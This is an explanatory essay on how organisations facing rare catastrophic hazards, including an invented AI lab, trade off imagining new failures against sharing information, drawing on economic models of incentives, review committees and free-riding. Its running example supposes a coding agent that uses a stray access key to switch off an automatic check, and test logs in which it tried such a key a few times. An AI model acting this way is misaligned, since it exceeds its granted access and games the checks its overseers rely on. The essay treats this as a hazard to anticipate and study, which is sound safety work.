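# Imagining rare failures and sharing what is known: how organisations that manage AI risk can balance the two

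## The two tasks and why they can conflict

Some organisations handle hazards that almost never cause harm but could cause a catastrophe. Nuclear plant operators and airlines are familiar examples, and AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a newer one. Such an organisation needs people who work out how things could go wrong in ways nobody has seen. It also needs its teams to share what they know and act on it together. An arrangement that helps meet one of these needs, such as a bonus, a reporting line or a rule about who may read which file, can make the other harder to meet.

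### Terms, and an invented lab

Imaginative anticipation means working out what failures could happen before there is data on them. People call its absence a "failure of imagination". The idea has a history in safety research. The bibliography of O'Reilly's *Resilience Engineering* lists a 2003 chapter by Adamski and Westrum on "requisite imagination", which its subtitle describes as the fine art of anticipating what might go wrong. Imaginative anticipation produces a scenario, which describes a course of events that could lead to a failure.

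Coordination means that units fit their actions together to reach a joint result. A unit here is any team, office or division that has its own tasks and answers for its own results. Information sharing is narrower and means that one unit passes facts, warnings or interpretations to another unit or organisation.

An imaginary AI lab has three units. A scenario team thinks up failures, a test team runs trials on each new model, and a release board decides whether the model goes out to customers. A member of the scenario team writes a page about the lab's new coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself. In her scenario, the agent has to repair a program that keeps failing an automatic check. It finds an access key that an engineer left in a log file and uses it to switch the check off. Nobody at the lab has seen a model do this, so her page is imaginative anticipation. She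 shares information when she sends the page to the test team. Coordination begins when the testers clear two days to build a trial with a planted key and the board agrees to wait for the result.

An organisation can easily have either sharing or coordination without the other. Testers can read the shared page without changing what they do that week. Units can also work together smoothly while passing each other hardly any information, if the board only wants a pass mark by Thursday. Too much coordination is also a problem, because if everyone works from one agreed list of twenty hazards, nobody looks for hazards that aren't on it.

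Now suppose the testers search their old logs and see that the agent found a key and tried it in 3 of 4,000 runs. The key had expired and nothing happened, which makes this a near miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies to AI an engineering method for tracing hazards, defines an incident as an unplanned and unacceptable event that results in a loss, and a near miss as such an event that causes no loss but could have under different conditions. An incident report is a record of a failure or near miss that someone passes on so that others can act on it.

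The boundaries of these definitions are still disputed. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD found that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether actual harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The definition determines what a company has to disclose. The imaginary lab may have three near misses to report, or one, or, under a strict rule, none.

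### Why rare hazards are different

Most organisations learn what is dangerous by counting how often things go wrong, but this method reveals very little about rare hazards. Suppose the lab has released twenty models without a disaster. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100 per release, there would still be about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no disasters in twenty releases. If it were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be about 98 per cent. The lab's record is therefore almost equally consistent with both risks, although one is ten times the other. To rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95 per cent confidence, the lab would need about 3,000 disaster-free releases of models that were all alike, but no two models are alike.

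In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) wrote, "Experience rarely generates a rare event." They concluded that experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident, because the plant runs year after year without a meltdown and the staff credit their own skill. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* argues that prior beliefs have the most influence on how people respond to such events, because people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn anything.

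One answer is to collect near misses, which are more common than accidents. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives this as a main reason for reporting systems, because near misses are numerous enough for statistical analysis that accidents are too rare to support. But people can draw different conclusions from the same near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a month of surveillance data from four airports, in which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. At John F. Kennedy airport, however, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions, or about once in 18,600. A reader could take this as proof that the system works or as a warning, and could interpret the expired key in the lab's logs in the same two ways.

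Another answer is to examine the single event closely as a story, rather than count it as one data point. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends this to the aviation industry, whose good safety record leaves it less and less to learn from. This helps, but the event doesn't show what would have happened had the key been valid. The analyst has to work that out, which already takes a little imaginative anticipation.

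Success against a rare hazard is also invisible. If the planted-key trial leads the lab to fix its agent, no failure occurs, which is also what the lab would see if the danger had never been real. The title of Repenning and Sterman (2001), *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, comes from an engineer at a car company. Feedback on neglect also comes late. Repenning and Sterman found that supervisors who put off maintenance get a period of higher output before the machines begin to fail. With a catastrophic hazard, the first clear feedback may be the catastrophe itself, and there may be no later chance to use the lesson.

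### Four sources of conflict

The clearest conflict is over time and attention. When the testers spend a day on the planted key, they lose a day for the standing tests that the board is waiting for, and when the scenario team spends an afternoon in planning meetings, it produces no new scenarios. Repenning and Sterman modelled a similar choice, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve their processes. In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process. Hours spent on improvement raise capability, but only after a delay, so people under pressure cut those hours. In their worked example, managers demand the equivalent of six more hours of work a week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement. The managers see only the six-hour gain, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold.

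Process improvement differs from imagining disasters, though the benefits of both are delayed and uncertain. The case studies also suggest that imagining failures and sharing knowledge do not only compete with each other, because under a deadline people can neglect both in favour of the product. One manager described an engineer who saved time by not writing up her simulation for a shared library, which helped her project but left her colleagues without the result.

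Rewards create a different conflict. If the lab pays scenario writers for original scenarios under their own names, they have reason to keep half-formed ideas to themselves and little reason to help the testers. If it pays everyone for a joint result, such as a release on time, anyone who raises an awkward scenario costs all her colleagues money. Individual accountability can also silence people. Repenning and Sterman report that engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first.

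Scoring people on accuracy may not solve this. Slides on anticipatory thinking from the National Academies list forecasting accuracy among the misguided ways to evaluate analysts. This makes sense, because analysts can score well by naming likely events and leaving out remote ones. The slides also list rigorous review processes as misguided. That is harder to accept, because the release board is a review process, and a scenario has no effect unless it reaches one.

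Early agreement on one interpretation is a subtler danger, because agreement also allows people to act. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes organisations as balancing the need to agree on what an event meant against the need to get its meaning right. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) retells Karl Weick's account of the Mann Gulch wildfire, in which thirteen firefighters died. The crew took the blaze for a "ten o'clock fire", one they would contain by ten the next morning. Signs to the contrary appeared fairly soon, but the crew leader had told everyone to eat dinner, and another man stopped to take photographs. On Weick's reading, the others concluded from this calm that the fire could not be serious.

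Scholars dispute how such agreement forms. Many attribute the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to groupthink, the pressure towards unanimity in a close-knit group, at a meeting on the eve of the launch. According to Roberto, the sociologist Diane Vaughan objected that the meeting had 34 participants, some of whom did not know one another, and that engineers had come over years to accept damage to the rocket's seals as normal. The cause affects which remedy would work, because appointing a devil's advocate might help against groupthink in one meeting but would do much less against a standard that had slipped over dozens of small decisions.

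Secrecy is the last reason the two tasks can conflict. The scenario about the access key is close to a set of instructions, so the lab has a good reason to let few people read it. But restricting information does harm beyond the loss of the withheld facts. Levinthal and March argue that barriers between subunits reduce what people know of each other's work, then what they consider relevant, until each unit looks for solutions only in its own domain. They were writing about barriers to attention between departments in general. Deliberate secrecy should have much the same effect, though this is an inference.

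Barriers also have benefits. Levinthal and March argue that closely linked units detect problems well but diagnose them poorly, because so much is changing at once, while separated units diagnose problems better but do not share them. A scenario writer who has never seen the testers' list may also think of something missing from it.

### Where each task needs the other

A scenario protects people only if it reaches someone who can run the test, change the model or hold the release, and organisations are often bad at this step. Kudesia and Reb (2018), in *Mindfulness and the Risk-Resilience Trade-off in Organizations*, point out that where managers plan and front-line staff carry out the plan, near misses are unlikely to reach the planners. Staff competence can make this worse. Nurses often improvise a way round a problem on the ward, so the managers who could remove the cause seldom hear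 of it. Similarly, a tester in the lab who deletes stray keys before each run without telling anyone keeps the problem from the people who could fix it.

Imagining failures also depends on facts shared from elsewhere. The 3 runs in 4,000 remain an unremarkable entry in a test log until someone in the scenario team reads it and asks what else the agent tries when it is stuck. People with some knowledge of a field are also better able to see which new facts matter. Shared reports vary in quality, though. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* acknowledges that many reports only remind operators of hazards they already understand and find difficult to avoid.

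According to slides on the website of Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California remind themselves that they have not yet experienced, or deduced, every way the plant could fail. The first reminder is a reason to keep collecting reports and the second is a reason to keep inventing scenarios, and doing one does not remove the need for the other.

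### Pay, authority and access

Managers who want more imagination or more coordination can change three things: incentives (what the organisation pays and promotes people for), authority (who can order a test or stop a release) and access (who sees which information). Discussions often fail to distinguish them. Levinthal and March sort the usual remedies for too little exploration into incentives, structure, beliefs and the selection of people. Their "structure" includes much of both authority and access, which are worth separating.

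If the lab doubles the bonus for original scenarios, it will get more of them, but testers who are still accountable only for the release date won't read them. If the scenario team can hold a release for a week, the testers will read what it sends, but a team that cannot see the test logs will use its power on poor guesses. If the lab opens the logs to everyone but leaves pay alone, testers judged on how many tests they finish will have no reason to annotate a log so that an outsider can follow it. Kudesia and Reb describe a common mismatch of this kind, in which front-line employees have the most direct information but no authority to adjust the plan.

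The levers also affect one another over time, as when promotion rules change who holds authority. Repenning and Sterman found that companies rewarding last-minute rescues gradually fill their senior management with rescuers, who favor people like themselves.

Reorganisations are hard to learn from because they change several things at once. If a lab moves its scenario writers into the test team, they get a new manager who decides their bonus, a new place in the chain of decisions and a new set of files. If the merged team then catches more failures, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

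### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence comes from models, experiments, official inquiries and field data, and none of these can replace the others. A mathematical model or simulation shows that a mechanism can produce an outcome, given its assumptions. Repenning and Sterman simulated one hypothetical process twice from the same starting point. Putting more hours into work raised performance at first, but it later fell below its starting level. Putting more hours into improvement lowered performance at first, then raised it permanently above that level. The simulation shows that such a trap is possible, but not how many real companies are in it.

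Experiments can establish cause because the researcher assigns people to conditions at random, so a difference in results beyond chance comes from the conditions. But the groups are usually small, and the participants risk neither their careers nor a real disaster.

Official inquiries supply detail that experiments lack. Roberto cites John Carroll's point that accident investigations give researchers rich descriptions of how individuals, groups and organisations work and fail. But investigators already know the outcome, so the ignored warning is easier to pick out than it was at the time. Organisations with the same bad habits but better luck get no inquiry, so researchers have nothing to compare the failures with.

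Field data, such as counts of incident reports across many plants or hospitals, can reveal patterns that no single case would. But the organisations produce the numbers themselves. If a plant's near-miss reports double in a year, the plant may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have stopped hiding near misses.

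## Economic models of incentives inside one organisation

Economists who study organisations start by observing that people know things about their own work that their managers do not, and that they put their effort where the rewards are. Models built on these observations can show when units left to themselves will cooperate too little, and when a manager will make them cooperate too much. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) sets several such models beside famous corporate disasters. It treats the disasters as parables and does not claim that they prove the mechanisms.

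### Central control or local choice

In Garicano and Rayo's model of coordination, two workers answer to a principal, the economists' word for whoever is in charge. The workers can do a joint task, which produces a value V, or separate tasks, which produce v1 and v2. A worker who turns up alone for the joint task produces nothing. The values v1 and v2 are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All three people know V, but only the workers know v1 and v2. Garicano and Rayo suggest picturing two restaurants that can share one menu or each suit their own customers.

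Someone who knew everything would choose the joint task whenever V is at least as large as v1 + v2. Under central control, the principal cannot see when to make an exception, so she always imposes the joint task and gets V. This can lead to too much coordination. For example, if V is 1.1 and the separate tasks happen to be worth 0.9 and 0.7, she gets 1.1 instead of 1.6.

Under decentralisation, each worker decides whether to coordinate by comparing V/2, an equal share of the joint value, with the value of working alone. If V is 1.1, a worker whose own task is worth 0.6 turns down a share of 0.55, even if the colleague's task is worth only 0.2. The workers then coordinate too little, producing 0.8 in total when they could have produced 1.1.

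Separate work produces 1 on average. Both workers join when each worker's separate task is worth less than V/2, which has probability V²/4. In those cases the separate tasks would have produced an average of V/2 in total, so joining adds V/2. Decentralisation therefore produces an average of 1 + (V²/4 × V/2), or 1 + V³/8. Central control does better than this only if V exceeds √5 − 1, about 1.24. With full information, the average would be V + (2 − V)³/6 for any V between 1 and 2.

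| | V = 1.1 | V = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Decentralisation | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Full information | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| How often the workers choose the joint task | 30% | 42% |
| How often the joint task would be best | 60% | 76% |

At V = 1.3, taking control gains the principal about 0.03, but learning what the separate tasks are worth would gain her a further 0.06. The figures for decentralisation are also optimistic, because they assume that the workers reach the best of several stable outcomes. If each worker expects the other to stay away, both do, and the result falls to 1, which makes central control better for any V above 1.

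Garicano and Rayo list their model's simplifications. Workers don't need to be motivated to work hard, the principal knows no more about V than they do, and the only options are a shared menu or two separate ones. They expect the same trade-off in a richer setting, where a manager rewarded for local results will favour local projects, a head office rewarded for joint results will favour too much coordination, and talking will not resolve the disagreement because each side will exaggerate its own case.

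The model partly fits an organisation where the separate tasks are the search for new scenarios and the joint task is coordinated testing, though Garicano and Rayo do not make this comparison. As in the model, a scenario writer usually knows better than a director whether this week's idea is worth pursuing. But a separate task in the model has value by itself, whereas a scenario is worth little until testers use it. Workers in the model also collect the full value of their separate tasks, while a scenario writer receives none of the value of preventing a disaster. She may therefore abandon her search too readily, although in the model she would be reluctant to give it up.

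The even spread of values between 0 and 1 also fits poorly, since most scenarios lead nowhere and a few matter enormously. Suppose each separate task has a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average is still 0.5. With V at 1.1, central control still yields 1.10. Workers who know the values would work alone when their own task was worth 50, giving a combined average of about 2.08. Workers who could not tell in advance would each expect 0.5 from working alone and 0.55 from joining, so they would always join and get 1.10 again. The case for leaving a scenario team alone therefore depends heavily on whether its members can tell a valuable idea from a worthless one before anyone has tested it.

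Real organisations can also lose both the savings from coordination and the initiative that independence should protect. After the car makers Daimler and Chrysler merged, top managers did not impose the common standards that were supposed to justify the merger, so the company did not get the savings. According to accounts that Garicano and Rayo cite, Chrysler's managers still lost much of their drive because powerful superiors in Stuttgart might overrule them.

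### When one task is easier to measure

Garicano and Rayo class the failure to cooperate as a multitasking problem. When one task is easier to measure and reward than another, people neglect the other. The classic analysis, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach what the tests covered instead of encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and expression, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

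Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes. A job done with no care is worthless. If the homeowner pays any bonus for speed, the contractor takes no care, because only the time he spends on speed earns him more. With a fixed fee he still does some work, because the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, and up to that point he will divide his time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the homeowner values speed and can measure it.

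This result is extreme because the assumptions are. An hour of speed tires the contractor exactly as much as an hour of care, and care is indispensable. A more general formula in the same article allows for other cases. If the worker does not mind risk, it can be written as

best rate of pay for the measured task = B1 + B2 × s

where B1 is the value of one more hour of measured work, B2 is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work, and s is the change in unmeasured hours that one more measured hour brings about. If the worker dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the rate is smaller.

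Suppose an hour of standard testing at the imaginary AI lab is worth 10 and an hour of scenario search is worth 16. If each extra hour of testing displaces half an hour of search, s is −0.5 and the best rate is 2. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −6, and the lab should not reward testing at all. But testing might also make search easier, because people who run trials notice odd behaviour. If an extra hour of testing led to a quarter of an hour more search, the best rate would be 14. Whether a bonus for the measurable task does harm depends on whether the two tasks compete or support each other, and a lab cannot tell from the theory which of these cases it is in.

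Incentives can discourage both imagining rare failures and coordinating with others. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against rewarding individual projects when people also work in teams and nobody can tell who contributed what. If a lab pays a bonus for finished tests, which are easy to count, people spend less time writing scenarios and helping other units.

An organisation has other tools besides pay. It can make neglected work more attractive by cutting the rewards for competing work. It can also forbid the competing work at certain times or divide up jobs differently. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two workers, the best arrangement puts the tasks that are hardest to measure into one job and the easiest into the other, with strong incentives only in the second. This is an argument for a separate scenario team on a fixed salary, alongside a test team with targets. However, such a scenario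 team is likely to run into trouble in two areas that the model leaves out, which are the benefits of having the same person do related tasks and the need for one worker to hand something to the other.

Some field evidence fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. These patterns could have other explanations, and none of this evidence concerns safety work.

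### Paying for foresight

If an organisation rewards a scenario writer according to whether her scenarios come true, she may go unrewarded for years even if she was right about every danger. Suppose she has written 20 independent scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The probability that none happens in five years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

A manager might at first think a writer equally likely to be the good one or a colleague whose 20 scenarios are all impossible. If none of the writer's scenarios happens in five years, she should still put the chance that this is the good writer at about 27 per cent. She would have to wait about 15 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the good writer's scenarios happen. Garicano and Rayo report that managers at the oil company BP's refineries stayed in a job for less than two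 years on average.

These numbers are optimistic, because if all 20 scenarios share one cause and would happen together, the chance of five years with no failure rises to 95 per cent. And since successful prevention leaves no evidence that the prediction was right, a bonus for correct predictions would in effect pay the writer most when everyone had ignored her warnings.

Rarity also protects people who create the danger. Garicano and Rayo model a manager who earns a bonus for reaching a target and can shape a project's risks however he likes, as long as its average result stays the same. Suppose the average is 9, the target is 10 and the worst possible result is −90. His best choice is a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of yielding exactly 10 and a 1 per cent chance of yielding −90. If the worst possible result were −990, he could reach the target 999 times in 1,000, so his record looks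 safer when the possible disaster is worse. In an extended version of the model, he also works less hard, because the gamble already makes him likely to reach the target.

Garicano and Rayo see this pattern in the insurer AIG, which sold protection against bond defaults before the financial crisis of 2008. Its regulator took 14 years without losses as a sign that the business was safe. The model implies that steady and apparently easy profits should have prompted closer scrutiny. The usual remedies are to reclaim bonuses after later losses or to pay staff in shares they cannot sell for years. But even with a five-year delay, the manager with a 1 per cent annual risk would have only about a 5 per cent chance of a loss before the delay ended.

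If a lab can't judge the work by its outcomes, it has to reward something else. Effort is the easiest substitute, but counting hours or scenarios recreates the multitasking problem inside the scenario team. A writer who gets a bonus per page can turn one idea about a stray access key into ten pages about ten kinds of key. A fixed salary avoids this and relies on people who like the work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the contractor does in their model.

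Quality of reasoning comes closer to what the lab wants. A reviewer can ask whether each step in a scenario could follow from the one before, what evidence would refute it, and whether it adds anything to the existing list. But reviewers can be biased. Garicano and Rayo cite research in which supervisors with more discretion gave more lenient ratings that were bunched closely together. They also cite economist Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", in which staff avoid contradicting what a manager already believes because she may conclude that they have misunderstood the problem. A reviewer who judges this way would mark down a scenario that nobody expected.

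Use by others is the measure that most directly joins the two tasks. The lab could credit a writer when testers build a trial from her scenario or engineers change the model because of it. According to Garicano and Rayo, the consultancy McKinsey does something similar when it considers in promotion decisions whether consultants share knowledge with offices in other countries. A writer judged this way has a reason to explain her ideas clearly and to learn what testers can do. But she also has a reason to write scenarios that are easy to test and unlikely to annoy anyone, and a scenario may go unused because it is important enough to delay a release.

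People can learn to score well on each of these substitute measures, so the multitasking argument is a reason to give each one only modest weight in pay.

### Who may pass on a warning

Once someone has written a warning, others decide whether it goes further. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines how the arrangement of fallible judges affects which projects an organisation accepts. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, a project that one judge rejects gets a second chance with another, while in a hierarchy it has to pass both judges in turn. The model was meant to describe markets and bureaucracies, but the same arithmetic applies to warnings.

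Suppose that each reviewer passes 60 per cent of true warnings and 10 per cent of false ones, and that reviewers judge independently. If either of two reviewers can escalate a warning, a true one fails only when both reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, and a false one passes with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If both must agree, a true warning passes with probability 0.6², or 36 per cent, and a false one with probability 0.1², or 1 per cent. The table adds committees of three and shows how 1,000 warnings, 10 of them true, would fare under each rule.

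| Rule | True warnings passed | False warnings passed | True ones out of 10 | False ones out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 99 |
| Either of two | 84% | 19% | 8.4 | 188 |
| Both of two | 36% | 1% | 3.6 | 10 |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% | 9.4 | 268 |
| Two of three | 65% | 3% | 6.5 | 28 |

The "either" and "both" rules differ only in how they treat mixed reviews, where one reviewer says yes and the other no. In this example, escalating the mixed cases catches 4.8 more true warnings and lets through about 178 more false ones, or 37 false alarms for each extra true warning. "Either may escalate" is therefore better if missing a true warning is more than 37 times as bad as chasing a false one. If chasing a false warning takes two days of a tester's time, missing a possible catastrophe would easily be that much worse, but missing a small flaw in a model's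 spelling would not.

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. If members are equally prone to both kinds of error, a simple majority is best when accepting every proposal would break even. The committee should require more votes when accepting everything would lose money, and fewer when it would make money. For warnings, this calculation includes the harm from a missed disaster as well as the number of false alarms, so the rarity of true warnings does not by itself justify requiring more votes. Larger committees take more work, however. In the table, "two of three" makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it needs up to three reviews instead of one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat this balance between fuller evaluation and its cost as part of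 the design problem.

Whether a rule is strict depends on the decision it applies to. If a lab requires two managers to both approve a release, either can stop it, so the rule is strict for releases but lenient for warnings. Sah and Stiglitz note that requiring approvals is equivalent to allowing vetoes, except that vetoes need more communication because each unit has to tell the others what it has blocked.

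The fixed probabilities are the weakest part of the example, since people change their standards when the rules change. A reviewer who can escalate alone knows that nobody will check her decision. In the model of Sah and Stiglitz, she also knows that some of what reaches her has already been rejected elsewhere, so she becomes stricter. If each reviewer became strict enough to pass only 50 per cent of true warnings and 6 per cent of false ones, "either may escalate" would pass 75 per cent of true warnings and 12 per cent of false ones. Once Sah and Stiglitz allowed for such adjustments, they could no longer say in general which structure accepts more good projects. In one case they solved fully, with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy did better when good projects were in the minority.

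Requiring several approvals hurts unfamiliar ideas most. Sah conjectures that judges are especially likely to reject very good projects that have no past examples. He mentions Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, which two journals turned down before one of them accepted it. Suppose two reviewers, judging independently, would each pass a true but strange scenario only 20 per cent of the time. The scenario gets through 36 per cent of the time if either reviewer can escalate it, and 4 per cent of the time if both must agree.

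An approval rule affects how well effort is rewarded, even if nobody intended it to. Sah argues that inventors will stop producing unfamiliar ideas if the organisation almost always rejects them, partly because much of their reward is seeing an idea used. Sah and Stiglitz similarly argue that a hierarchy has to offer more for each accepted project to get the same effort. For the ordinary warnings in the table, a writer paid only for those that pass would need about 2.3 times as much for each one under "both must agree".

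### Centralisation and herding

A second reviewer helps only if she might see something the first missed. If two reviewers always reach the same verdict, the "either may escalate" rule catches 60 per cent of true warnings, the same as one reviewer alone. They may agree because they trained together, or because one hears the other's opinion first. Economists call it herding when people follow the judgement of others instead of their own evidence.

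*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applies organisational economics to the questions raised by two American commissions, one on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the other on the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. According to an automated index of causal claims in economics papers, the working-paper version claims that centralising intelligence work improves information sharing and increases herding. The index also lists a claim that the FBI performed poorly because it combined incompatible missions, an explanation close to the multitasking problem.

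In the example of the lab's two reviewers, the two effects of centralisation could offset each other. Suppose that moving them into one office lets them share files, so that each recognises 70 per cent of true warnings instead of 60. If they still judge independently and either may escalate, together they catch 91 per cent. If they settle on one opinion, they catch 70 per cent, which is less than the 84 per cent they caught when they worked apart with less information. They would also raise fewer false alarms, so the joint office is not worse in every respect. A lab could in principle get the gain from sharing facts without the loss from sharing conclusions by opening the files to both reviewers and collecting their verdicts before they talk.

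This would be harder in practice than in theory. A file often contains somebody's interpretation, and choosing which facts to include is also a judgement. Reviewers who report to the same boss also share a reason to reach the conclusion she prefers.

### What superiors do not hear

Two more models by Garicano and Rayo deal with information that fails to reach the top of an organisation. In the simpler one, a boss must decide whether to continue or stop a project. Her subordinate knows whether the news about it is good, bad or terrible, but she cannot check what he tells her. Suppose the project has a 90 per cent chance of success after good news, 30 per cent after bad news and none after terrible news. The boss gets 10 for a success and 4 for stopping early, so she would want to stop after bad news. The subordinate also gets 10 for a success but only 1 for stopping, so he would rather continue.

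He will then recommend going ahead after both good and bad news, and stopping only after terrible news. The boss knows this but still does best to follow his advice, because good news is common enough in this example. A lab with this problem would hear that its coding agent had deleted a customer's files, but not that the agent had tried an expired key three times. Raising the subordinate's reward for a stopped project from 1 to at least 3 would make it in his interest to advise honestly. The software company Siebel Systems similarly tied the pay and promotion of both salespeople and engineers to customer satisfaction, which gave them less reason to exaggerate to each other.

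Even a subordinate who wants exactly what his boss wants may leave her uninformed. Garicano and Rayo's last model of communication, which they believe to be new, concerns facts that outsiders could later verify. Shareholders or a court can punish a boss who asks for the facts, learns that the news is not good, continues and fails, but a boss who never asked can say that she did not know.

Suppose the chances of good, bad and terrible news are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the chances of success are the same as before, and the penalty is heavy enough to make an informed boss stop after anything but good news. If she gets 10 for success and 4 for stopping, she expects 6.3 if she stays ignorant and 7.0 if she asks, so she asks. Now suppose the firm doubles her reward for success to 20 to make her care more about the project. She then expects 12.6 if she stays ignorant and 12.4 if she asks, so she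 no longer asks. A higher chance of terrible news would give her more reason to ask, because she would gain more from being able to stop.

In the formal model, the boss avoids the question. Garicano and Rayo also describe subordinates who protect a superior by never collecting the facts, or by never setting them out where others could find them. They cite a report that in 2002, when discussing the interrogation of terrorism suspects, the White House counsel told President George W. Bush that "for your own protection you don't need to know the details". An inquiry into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery quoted a finding about an earlier accident, that staff under cost pressure stopped asking the right questions. That case is less clear, because workers there also feared punishment for themselves, and that fear would keep them silent even if the boss wanted to know.

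The model suggests a problem for organisations that try to imagine failures in advance, though Garicano and Rayo do not discuss it. A director can set aside a written scenario as one conjecture among many, but a test log showing that the agent used a planted key records a fact that a court could read. A director with a large bonus for an on-time release therefore has a reason to praise the scenario team and never order the test.

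Asking for information can expose a boss to punishment, and Garicano and Rayo see two opposite ways to break that link. One is to give outsiders the information whether or not the boss asks for it, for instance through a risk officer who reports to the board instead of the chief executive, so that ignorance no longer protects her. The other is to keep internal advice confidential, so that the boss can ask without creating evidence against herself, though this leaves outsiders with less to learn from. Openness can also discourage imagination. Garicano and Rayo note, from work by the economist Andrea Prat, that people may conform when they know others can observe what they do. A scenario writer who expects her page to appear in a lawsuit will hesitate to write it.

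## Economic models of sharing between competitors

Competing firms have no common manager who could impose a joint task on them, as the principal could in Garicano and Rayo's coordination model. Each AI lab decides for itself how hard to look for hazards and what to tell its rivals. A lab that expects to read about hazards in a rival's reports has less reason to look for them itself. Economists call this free-riding, or benefiting from other people's effort without contributing.

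### Two labs looking for one hazard

Suppose two AI labs face the same hidden hazard. A search costs a lab 3 and has a 50 per cent chance of finding the hazard, whatever the other lab finds. A lab that knows of the hazard avoids a loss of 10. If the labs share nothing, each expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 from searching, so both search, for a joint expected gain of 4.

Now suppose they share every finding. If one lab is searching, a second search raises the chance of finding the hazard from 50 to 75 per cent. The second search would be worth 5 to the two labs together, but the second lab would receive only 2.5 of that and bear the full cost of 3, so it relies on the first lab instead. The searcher then gains 2 and the free-rider gains 5, for a total of 7. If both searched and shared, the total would be 0.75 × 20 − 6 = 9.

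Sharing raises the joint gain from 4 to 7 without making either lab safer. Each lab has a 50 per cent chance of knowing about the hazard with or without sharing, and the extra 3 is the cost saved by skipping one search. The chance that neither lab finds the hazard also rises, from 25 to 50 per cent, which would matter a great deal if two accidents were more than twice as bad as one.

The labs also have to decide which of them will search. If neither knows what the other will do, each may search 80 per cent of the time, the rate at which a lab gains as much by searching as by free-riding. The joint gain then averages 8, but there is a 4 per cent chance that neither searches. A lab can also make sure it is the one that free-rides by refusing to share. If lab A keeps its findings secret while lab B shares, B has to search for itself, and A reads B's result and gains 5. If both labs reason this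 way, neither shares, and the joint gain falls back to 4.

### When shared knowledge replaces a firm's own effort

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found a similar pattern in a more general model. The United States government was then encouraging companies to exchange reports of computer break-ins through industry centres. In the model, two firms each protect one set of data, and a breach costs a firm a fixed amount. The chance of a breach falls as the firm spends more on security, and also as its partner spends more and shares more of the results. Gordon and colleagues assume that the partner's spending and sharing never make a firm's next dollar of security spending more effective, and may make it less effective. They also assume that neither firm profits from the other's breach, so that ordinary rivalry does not hide subtler obstacles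 to sharing.

A firm therefore never spends more on security with sharing than without it. In the simplest version, shared knowledge replaces the firm's own spending dollar for dollar. If two firms would each spend 10 alone and each passes on half of what it learns, each will spend 6.67, because 6.67 plus half of 6.67 is 10. Both firms are then as secure as before and spend two-thirds as much.

In other versions of the model, sharing changes a firm's security as well as its spending. Under one of the formulas that Gordon and colleagues try, a firm with 100 at stake that benefits from 3 units of its partner's spending cuts its own from 9 to 4, and its chance of a breach still falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Under another, spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm's total expected cost falls in both cases, so sharing can save a firm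 money while making it slightly less secure.

When firms free-ride on each other's knowledge, one can spend too little while another spends more than is best for the group. In one example, two firms would spend 10 and 8 alone. When they share, the first passes on a quarter of what it learns and the second passes on half. In the model, they then spend about 6.9 and 6.3. Spending 6.4 and 8.4 would be best for the two together, so only the second firm, whose knowledge helps its partner more, should spend more.

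These results assume that someone can enforce sharing at no cost. If firms can choose how much to share, the model predicts that they will share nothing. The more a firm tells its partner, the less the partner spends on security, and the less information the partner has to share in return. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an industry centre. This fits the prediction, but companies that feared for their reputations would also stay silent.

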